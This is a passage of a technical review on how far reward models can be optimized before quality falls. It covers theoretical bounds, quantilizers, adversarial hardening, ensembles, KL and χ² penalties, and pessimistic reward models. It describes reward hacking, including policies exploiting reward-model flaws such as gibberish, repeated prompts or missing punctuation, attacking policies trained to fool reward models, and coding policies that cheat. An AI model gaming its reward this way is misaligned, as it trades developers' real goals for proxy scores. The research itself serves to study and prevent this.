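| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 5.41 | −0.04 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | −7.2 | 0.09 |

At r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is largest at about 10 samples and falls to zero before 60. At r = 0.99, it is largest at about 60 samples and stays positive until a little over 1,000. A more accurate proxy makes the guaranteed gain peak higher and at a larger n. But for any r below 1, the guaranteed gain eventually falls to zero, because √χ² grows roughly with the square root of n and the proxy gain grows much more slowly.

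The table gives worst-case values, so quality may have improved even where the number is negative. In the normal case above, a proxy with r = 0.9 would still be improving the true reward at 1,000 samples. A positive number means that the optimized policy is guaranteed to be better than the starting one, but it may already be past its peak.

Of the guarantees discussed here, this one is the closest to being usable, because r concerns only ordinary responses. To estimate r, a team could sample responses from the starting policy, have people rate them carefully, and compare the ratings with the proxy scores. Random noise in the ratings would make the measured correlation too low, which errs on the safe side.

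Rare flaws are more dangerous because they are easy to miss in a sample. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by 30 standard deviations. Its true correlation is about 0.96, but 90% of the time a sample of 1,000 responses would include no overrated response, and the measured correlation would be 1.

When the correlation is measured across many prompts, part of it may also arise because some prompts are easier than others. The policy can't exploit that part because it can't choose its prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which the correlation is positive and a better policy exists, but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. A team should therefore compare responses to the same prompt.

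For reinforcement learning, the team would also have to estimate χ², and a few responses with huge probability ratios can dominate the estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues, who turn the bound into a training penalty, discarded the most extreme 1% at each end when they estimated χ² in simulated control tasks. This made training more stable but can hide the rare responses that χ² is meant to detect.

### Limiting harm without trusting the reward

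Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a guarantee that holds for any proxy. A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No response becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the starting policy, so the expected amount of any kind of harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, a harm that occurred once in 100,000 responses occurs at most once in 1,000. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no response more than n times as probable.

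To choose q, a team has to know how often the starting policy causes harm and how much harm is acceptable. It can only roughly estimate the first number. If none of 10,000 responses is harmful, the starting policy's rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). To keep the rate after optimization below 1%, the team would then need a q of at least 0.03, which corresponds to best-of-33.

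This calculation doesn't depend on the reward. A more robust reward improves the responses a quantilizer picks at a given q, but it doesn't justify a smaller q. The guaranteed range widens only if the starting policy becomes safer or the team accepts more harm.

### Stopping when the path bends

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. For a single prompt, a policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of all possible responses, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. An optimizer that follows the steepest path moves straight along the proxy's direction until the probability of some response reaches zero. It then has to move along the boundary. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the argument, the proxy and the true reward can start to diverge there.

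Suppose the team knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Every step then raises the true reward as long as the path makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy's direction, so the rule is to stop when the path reaches that angle. If every possible response counts equally, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards. A correlation of 0.9 makes θ about 26° and stops the optimizer at 64°, while 0.99 makes θ about 8° and stops it at 82°. A better proxy therefore allows a later stop, but the rule has to hold for the worst true reward within θ, so it may stop the optimizer long before the actual true reward peaks.

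The rule is hard to apply to a language model. The angle depends on every possible response, including gibberish that the starting policy almost never produces, so a sample of ordinary responses isn't enough to measure it. Training also adjusts the model's parameters rather than following the steepest path through the space of probabilities.

### How much a safe reward must contain

Marklund and colleagues also ask what it would take to make unlimited optimization safe. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy fixed in advance. To keep its expected true reward above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

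(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips, one that succeeds with probability equal to the safety threshold and another with a success probability close to what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward.

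Suppose these two numbers are 0.5 and 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, they would need at least 2.3 billion. The designers can't know which outcomes will be within the agent's reach, so the proxy needs enough information to identify safe outcomes for a huge number of circumstances.

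The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. For a chat model, where an outcome is a prompt and its response, the theorem would require about 2.3 bits per prompt if all prompts are equally likely. Real reward models generalize from one prompt to another, so they probably need far fewer bits.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same true reward. They argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. Practitioners have no good way to measure p or count such groups, so they can't use the formula to certify that a particular reward is safe to maximize. The formula also doesn't apply if the designers keep updating the reward with new feedback while the agent acts.

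## Does a hardened reward model let training run longer?

The most direct test of a hardened reward model is to train the same policy twice, once on an ordinary reward model and once on the hardened one, and track response quality throughout. The prompts, algorithm and learning rate stay the same. Hardening tries to remove the rare errors that limit safe optimization, so it should let training run longer, but few studies have continued both runs until quality falls.

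### Training on successful attacks

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran the clearest comparison. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to fool the reward model and then uses its successes as training data:

1. Choose two reward models, the target of the attack and a second one for comparison, and put their scores on the same scale.
2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores high and the second model scores low.
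3. Keep the responses that the target rates above the average ordinary response and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly (more than 1.96 standard deviations above the normal level of disagreement).
4. Pair each of these with a good ordinary response, label the ordinary one as preferred, add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The researchers then attacked the new reward model and repeated the procedure. After two rounds the attack stopped working. No human labeled the new pairs, because a response that one reward model scores high and the other scores very low is almost always bad.

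As long as the target's score is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the attacking policy earns

target score − λ × second model's score,

and below that threshold it always earns less. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a good response that both models score at 1 earns 1 − 10 = −9, while a response scored at 1 by the target and −2 by the second model earns 1 + 20 = 21. The large λ matters because a plain difference between the scores would also reward good responses that one model merely likes more than the other. With equal weights, the share of successful attacks dropped from 93% to 16%.

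The attack also worked on leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed 100% of the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% on Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% on Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the new data helped in training by optimizing an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. In one setup, a gold reward model supplied the preference labels and measured the results. In the other, the labels came from a real preference dataset and language models judged the responses.

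In the second setup, training on the reward model hardened with Adv-RM improved on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as training on the ordinary one, which produced its best policy after about 80 steps. In the gold-model setup, the hardened reward model prevented most of the later decline, but its best policy was only slightly better than the best from ordinary training.

Two rounds of hardening tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 A100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia A100 chip). Ordinary training took 32 A100-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round of hardening added another 224 for an attacking policy and a new reward model. A team that can measure quality reliably could stop the ordinary run when quality peaks and get nearly as good a policy with a third of the computation. Adv-RM makes more sense for a team that can't tell when quality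 peaks, or that will use the same reward model for many runs.

The benefit barely showed on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, where the score went from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy rose by almost three points on difficult chat examples but fell by about one on ordinary chat. More attack data helped only up to about 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the final policy got worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar to one another.

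All these runs used a constant learning rate of 0.0000005 and four responses per prompt. They show that a hardened reward model can permit more steps, but they don't test larger steps or larger groups. Tripling the learning rate is not equivalent to tripling the number of steps, because with more steps the policy generates new responses and receives new scores between small updates.

### Less drift at the same settings

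Hardening doesn't require an attacking policy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined four simpler kinds of alteration: random edits to characters and words, replacements of tokens chosen to raise the score, insertions of unrelated sentences, and small changes to the numerical vectors that represent the tokens. For the first three, the training loss included the penalty

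w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²,

where w sets the strength. Altering a text at random or inserting an irrelevant sentence shouldn't improve it, so the reward model pays whenever the altered version scores higher. For the fourth, the reward model also had to rank the responses correctly after the change to their vectors.

The hardened reward models were harder to fool but still far from robust. The researchers took response pairs that the reward models ranked correctly and searched for edits that would make the rejected response score higher than the preferred one. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, random edits succeeded 93% of the time before hardening and 63% after. Plausible word substitutions proposed by another language model succeeded 99% of the time before hardening and 97% after, although they needed more edits after hardening. Average accuracy on two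 preference benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies on ordinary and hardened reward models at two strengths of the KL penalty. Policies trained on the hardened models had lower KL per token. The language model Gemini 3 Flash compared the finished 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. The table lists wins and losses for the first policy named in each row, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The hardened reward models in the table used medium-strength hardening.

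| Comparison | Weaker KL penalty (0.01) | Stronger KL penalty (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model against no training | 55.5% to 39.2% | 52.5% to 40.3% |
| Hardened reward model against no training | 57.5% to 38.4% | 55.4% to 37.4% |
| Hardened against ordinary reward model | 46.3% to 42.6% | 46.1% to 39.9% |

The hardened reward model produced modestly better policies that moved less from the starting policy. This fits the explanation that part of the KL from training on the ordinary reward model comes from exploiting its flaws. However, the results don't show that quality peaks later with the hardened model. The policy trained on the ordinary model did better against the untrained policy when a weaker penalty allowed more optimization, so it apparently had not yet reached its peak. The hardened model's lead was also smaller under the weaker penalty, although a reward that withstands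 more optimization should gain an advantage there. The difference between the two leads may be noise. The comparison supports higher quality at the tested settings but provides little evidence about how much further training could go.

A more strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary one, but the judge still preferred the policy trained with it. A team that selected reward models by held-out loss would have rejected the hardened model.

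### Keeping scores from becoming extreme

A reward model can also become more robust through a change to its loss, without any new examples. The usual loss rewards ever larger differences between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that this inflates the internal vectors from which the reward model computes its scores and makes their lengths vary more. They argue that the resulting overconfidence makes the scores unreliable on unfamiliar responses. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds

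λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

to the loss. Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on individual extreme scores, but the formula depends only on the average. A batch with one score of +100 and another of −100 incurs no penalty at all. The vectors did become much less variable in their measurements, so the method works, but perhaps less directly than the explanation suggests.

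One experiment used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one ordinary and one regularized, in separate runs. A separate gold reward model scored the responses. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training. With the regularized one, it kept rising until the end. In this experiment, regularization both allowed training to remain useful for longer and raised the best gold score reached. The size of either gain is unknown because the regularized run ended before the score peaked.

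Another experiment, with larger reward models, compared only the results of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge and corrects for response length, the regularized reward model led to a win rate of 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the ordinary one, and to responses that were 39% shorter.

As with Adv-RM, a benchmark average does not show the change. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the version that Hong and colleagues chose for training scored 70.2% overall, against 70.1% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on hard pairs, which have subtle differences, rose from 47.8% to 52.1%, while its accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. According to earlier research that they cite, accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, and accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

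### Averaged weights and mismatched responses

In *WARM*, an older study, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) found that a hardened reward model delayed a collapse but did not prevent it. They trained several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate, then averaged the models' parameters into a single reward model. Averaging tends to cancel mistakes that differ between the models, and it keeps the patterns they all share. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one, although the team has to train all its components.

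In summarization runs of about 8,000 steps, a separate control reward first rose and then fell. Averaging more reward models with WARM, up to ten, made the control reward peak higher and later, which postponed its collapse. The policy trained on an averaged reward model also beat one trained on a single model in 79.4% of comparisons.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) changes the preference data instead. To keep the reward model from scoring responses by length or format regardless of the prompt, it adds pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred over a response to a different prompt, however long or well formatted the second response is. It also adds pairs of two responses to other prompts, labeled as ties.

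With these additions, a reward model's RewardBench score rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy by direct preference optimization, which learns from ranked pairs of responses. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 52.49% with the hardened reward model and 33.46% with the ordinary one. This is a much larger improvement in the final policy than Hong and colleagues found, but each policy was measured at only one amount of training, so the result can't show whether the hardened reward model would also have tolerated more training.

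Bukharin and colleagues filled part of this gap by including RRM in their own comparison. RRM performed well, but training with Adv-RM was much more stable. Searching for a reward model's mistakes seems to widen the safe range more than adding random mismatches does. The two methods change the data in different ways, so a team could combine them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from many non-negative factors, most of them close to zero for any given response. This is meant to keep the reward model from relying on features such as length. On a difficult set of pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In a best-of-n test, the ordinary reward model failed as KL increased, while the new one's scores continued to agree with those of a gold reward model. This is evidence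 that the design widens the safe range of optimization in sampling.

Duan and colleagues' evidence from training is weaker than their reported averages suggest. They report that PPO with the new reward model raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.15 points for one policy and 6.57 for another, but the individual benchmark scores imply gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. For the second policy, three of the eight scores fell. The new reward model may produce better policies in some cases, but these final scores don't establish that it reliably raises peak performance or lets training run safely for longer.

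In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues both plotted quality against steps for several rewards. But they varied the grader's capability, so their results don't show what hardening would do for a reward model of a given size.

### Why the extra steps may be overestimated or underestimated

The measurements of true reward in these studies come mostly from other models, which may share the reward model's flaws. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the gold reward model in one setup and as one of the judges in the other, although their own attack showed that it rewards gibberish in long texts. Using language models as judges doesn't fully solve this problem. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% and DeepSeek-R1 71%. Part of the gap arose because the language models had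 to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. Still, a judge that misses obvious nonsense could make training look safe for too long with either an ordinary or a hardened reward model. If the judge shares more flaws with the ordinary one, it would understate the benefit of hardening.

Human evaluations were rare and small. Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of responses from the trained policy and the initial policy. The trained policy won 51% and lost 31%, but this doesn't show that people preferred it to a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

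Chance is another problem, because repeated runs of the same recipe can start exploiting the reward at different steps. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when exploitation will start, therefore treats the starting step as a probability distribution. Bukharin and colleagues used three random seeds in their gold-model setup. With three runs for each reward model, all the runs with the hardened model would outlast all the runs with the ordinary one 1 time in 20, even if hardening had no effect. The direction of their result is credible, but the factor of two to three is only a rough estimate.

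If quality is still rising when a hardened run stops, as in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the peak comes later and the experiment underestimates the safe range. It also can't show whether the reward prevents overoptimization or only delays it. Extending the run is a simple check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that policies trained on easier coding problems cheated less. To test whether they were just slower to start cheating, the researchers doubled training from 400 to 800 steps, and the rate of cheating hardly changed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that combining two rewards for image generators made exploitation milder and later, but it could still take over after long enough training.

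Adv-RM also misses responses that both reward models overrate, because it searches for responses on which the two disagree. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds are especially likely to share mistakes, because both learn whatever bias the data contain. If annotators favored long answers, both models probably will too. The attack can then fail after two rounds even though the length bias remains. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Averaging weights has the same limitation, since it cancels only mistakes that differ between models.

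Using models from different developers would help, but such models can share weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs that matched a good response with one designed to exploit a particular weakness. Every model had at least one weak category. When the exploit was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good response in only 21% of pairs and a model from another family in 40%. Those two would often agree on the wrong answer, and an attack based on their disagreement would not find those errors.

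Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another either. Tamber and colleagues found that training against small changes to token vectors made reward models somewhat more resistant to edits but didn't reliably protect them against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences, though, helped against edits. Paraphrase training, which teaches a reward model to give similar scores to texts with the same meaning, had little effect on resistance to any of their attacks. Yet in *reWordBench*, a language model judge preferred responses produced with a reward model trained this way to those produced with an ordinary one, so a reward model can evidently improve the final responses without becoming much harder to attack.

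A policy may also replace an old exploit with a new one. The shorter responses in the experiment by Hong and colleagues don't by themselves show an improvement, because the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues also shortened responses while making the policy overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the repaired reward and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery, as well as correctness. Tracking these measures under the original and hardened rewards until quality fell under both would show how many extra steps the hardening had made safe.

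## Do conservative objectives buy more room?

A team can leave the reward model as it is and change what training maximizes. Conservative objectives lower the value of responses that the reward model may be overrating, either because the policy has moved far from its starting point or because the reward is uncertain. The most common one is the KL penalty, though some recipes for checkable rewards leave it out.

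### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL,

where β is now the strength of the penalty, not the constant from the fitted curves. The ideal solution is exponential tilting with an optimization pressure of 1/β. It weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward, so a weaker penalty means more pressure. A run with a fixed β levels off at some KL, where any further reward would cost more in KL than it is worth.

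The KL penalty may only determine when optimization stops. In the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, it left the curve of gold score against KL unchanged, so it acted like early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

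If the finding holds generally, a KL penalty makes extra training steps less dangerous, but it doesn't raise the peak or move it to a higher KL. The team also has to find the right β, which is about as hard as knowing when to stop training.

The right KL budget may also differ between models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for unpredictable responses rather than for staying near its starting point. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. With the KL penalty, a learning rate of 0.000001 worked well. With the entropy bonus, all three models overoptimized at that rate. The smallest and largest trained stably at a tenth of that rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at a twentieth of it and never beat its starting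 policy.

According to Çağatan and Akgün, the difference arises because the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and opposes the drift, while the entropy bonus gives a response more reward as it becomes less probable. Even in the smallest model's stable runs, training without the bonus worked about as well. The 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely at a KL that the 1- and 6.9-billion models tolerated. Each setting had only one run, so this odd pattern may be partly chance. Gao and colleagues also found nearly the same peak KL for their two policy sizes. Still, a team that changes models has little reason to assume that its old KL budget is right.

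Training also uses its KL budget inefficiently. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL. Best-of-n came close to this limit in both of their tasks, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The researchers measured the same reward they optimized, so overoptimization does not explain the shortfall.

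Their theory also gives the true reward of the ideal policy at any β:

true gain = Cov(true reward, e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)),

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the starting policy. This extends the covariance rule for the first step of optimization to any amount of pressure. A team with a trusted measure of quality could use it to compare the peaks of several reward models before training a single policy. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 responses per prompt were typically enough for a stable estimate of the gain. Weak penalties need more, because a few high-scoring responses dominate the average, and no estimate can include flaws too rare to appear in the sample.

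The factor e^(r/β) also shows why weak penalties are dangerous. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that error multiplies the response's weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

The KL penalty takes no account of which rewards are reliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead describe the reward of each response by a probability distribution p, and derive a single cautious value from it. They imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, at a cost of β × KL(Q ‖ p). The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

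minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p × e^(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the definition of KL shows that the expression in brackets equals

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, and the cautious reward is

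−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the cautious reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has an estimate of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| β | Cautious reward of A | Cautious reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
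| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the discount and the KL penalty, so the discount grows as the team optimizes harder. At β = 0.5, the ordinary reward would increase B's probability 2.7 times as much as A's, while the cautious reward would increase A's probability 6 times as much as B's. In principle, this allows more optimization, because optimizing harder no longer favors responses whose high scores are mostly guesswork.

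The proposal includes no experiments, and it depends on how well σ² reflects the reward model's real uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives only a score, so σ² is usually estimated from disagreement among several reward models. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. The normal formula can also subtract too much for uncertainty. If eight of ten models score a response at 1 and the other two at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives −2.6, far below the lowest score, while the exact one gives −0.84.

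### Ensembles and the errors they share

Ensembles of reward models predate this theory. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from their formula. The mean is the formula's limit as β grows very large, the minimum is its limit as β approaches zero, and the variance penalty is its normal form with an adjustable coefficient.

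In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization under best-of-n. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance led to none up to 12,500 samples, and final quality was up to about 75% better than with single reward models, compared with up to about 30% better with noiseless labels. Both figures compare quality at the end of the run, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a higher peak and how much from avoiding the decline after it.

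PPO still overoptimized somewhat with either conservative rule unless the researchers added a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent this and did not noticeably lower performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly. The ensemble therefore needed a penalty only one twentieth as strong, which is good evidence of a wider safe range in that setup.

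Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using preferences from human annotators. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, but on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs were more robust than those that mixed only fine-tuning runs, and both were better than single models.

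None of the ensembles eliminated exploitation. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble all made the same mistakes.

Averaging scores, like averaging weights, cancels only the mistakes that differ between models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the ensemble grows, the optimized policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized on the biased reward the models share. With k models, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

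A variance penalty doesn't solve this, because an error that all the models share doesn't make their scores differ. Suppose five models all overrate padded answers by one point and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the independent error to 0.22, and at β = 1 the penalty subtracts about 0.13 points. Most of the overrating remains, and the policy can exploit it. Mixing models from different pretraining runs helps only to the extent that it reduces the shared error.

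Disagreement is also only weakly related to the quality of ordinary responses. In a setup with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the gold score and the uncertainty estimated from two reward models. It was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from their attacking policy. They suggest that penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise.

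These correlations support using disagreement to flag unusual responses rather than to make fine distinctions in quality. The variance formula partly does this already, since at β = 1 it subtracts only 0.02 points for a standard deviation of 0.2 but 0.72 points for a standard deviation of 1.2. However, the attacking policy had learned to produce responses on which the two models disagreed, so the stronger correlation may not hold for mistakes in normal training.

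### Limiting how much any response can gain

A conservative objective can work without an estimate of uncertainty if it limits how much more probable any response can become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this by adding the χ² divergence to the penalty, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × (KL + χ²/2).

Let z be the factor by which optimization multiplies the probability of a response. With KL alone, the best policy satisfies β log z = r − c, where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. With the added χ² term it satisfies

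β(z + log z) = r − c.

For large z, the logarithm is negligible, so z grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than about 1 + R/β times as probable, whereas KL alone allows up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The method, called χPO, changes only one line of DPO. DPO treats β log z as the reward of a response and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the preference data. χPO uses β(z + log z) instead.

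An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. A prompt has four possible responses. A decent one has a starting probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare ones start at 0.5% each, one excellent (reward 1) and the other bad (reward 0). The fourth, also with reward 0, starts at 49%. The preference data happen to include neither of the rare responses, and the learned reward swaps their values. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.255, and optimization changes it as follows.

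| β | True reward with KL alone | True reward with KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The KL policy is already worse than the starting policy at β = 0.1, because it puts about 60% of its probability on the rare bad response. The χ² policy is better than the starting policy at every β in the table, and its best result is higher than the KL policy's. In this example, changing the objective widens the safe range even though the reward is just as faulty.

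Huang and colleagues prove a general guarantee for χPO. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to

√((1 + χ²)/n),

where χ² measures how far that other policy is from the starting one. χPO can therefore compete with any policy whose typical responses the data cover well. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and the best β depends on quantities that the team doesn't know.

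Independent tests of χPO have been disappointing. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce its results. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, reimplemented it for the same Reddit summarization task. A language model judge preferred χPO's summaries to human ones 39.2% of the time, against 38.8% for DPO. In a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. These final scores show no clear gain in quality over DPO, though they don't test whether χPO tolerates more training.

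### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The best evidence that conservatism can extend the usable range comes from Xu and colleagues' own method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). It builds the caution into the reward model, so that the policy can maximize the reward without any KL penalty. It starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

(average score of the selected responses − average score of reference responses) + w × loss on the preference data.

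The selected responses are the ones that best-of-64 picks with the current reward model, and the reference responses come from a policy trained to imitate the dataset. Minimizing the first part lowers the scores of responses that the reward model scores exceptionally high. The loss on the preference data limits this because the reward model must still fit the annotators' choices, so a response can keep an exceptionally high score only if the data support it.

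Formally, this is a minimax problem, in which a policy maximizes the difference in scores while the reward model minimizes it. Training both is often unstable because each keeps changing. PET trains only the reward model. It doesn't need to train the policy because best-of-64 picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses, and no other way of choosing among them could give a higher average score under the current reward model.

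Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The table gives the share of test posts on which the judge preferred the policy's summary to the human one.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

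The starting policy had a win rate of 25.6%, so training on the ordinary reward without a penalty made it much worse. The pessimistic reward prevented this collapse, and the policy trained on it did better without the penalty than with it, which is a large increase in the range of safe optimization. But that policy used about 12 times as much KL as the best ordinary run, and its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher, which could be chance. With the penalty, the pessimistic reward did 4.2 points worse than the ordinary one, so the extra caution lowered the win rate when the policy stayed close to its starting point.

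Other comparisons suggest a somewhat larger gain in quality. When the judge compared the two best policies' summaries directly, it preferred those from PET 57.2% of the time. On the movie reviews, where the true reward was defined as the judge's sentiment score, PET with PPO reached 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Positive sentiment is a much simpler goal than a good summary, so this larger gain may not carry over to general assistants.

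In best-of-n sampling, PET's pessimistic reward gave higher win rates than the ordinary reward, but they did not peak at a larger n. With 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples, the pessimistic reward's win rates were 38.2%, 36.6%, 39.2% and 36.8%. The ordinary reward's were 28.4%, 32.0%, 32.0% and 34.2%, so it was still improving at the largest n. A team using PET could save computation by drawing only 16 samples, since drawing more did not consistently raise the win rate.

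The four PPO runs also don't show where performance peaks with either the ordinary or the pessimistic reward model. An ordinary run with a weaker penalty might have beaten 40.2% at a KL somewhere between 9 and 193, and the pessimistic run might have been better before it reached 114. Xu and colleagues prove that PET's best-of-n policy can compete with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, but this guarantee doesn't extend to PPO. Best-of-64 uses at most 3.2 nats of KL by the usual formula. All policies and reward models had 1 billion parameters, and one language model judged all the summaries. If that judge shares the pessimistic reward model's mistakes, the run at KL 114 could be worse than it looks.

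### Can conservatism make exploitation worse?

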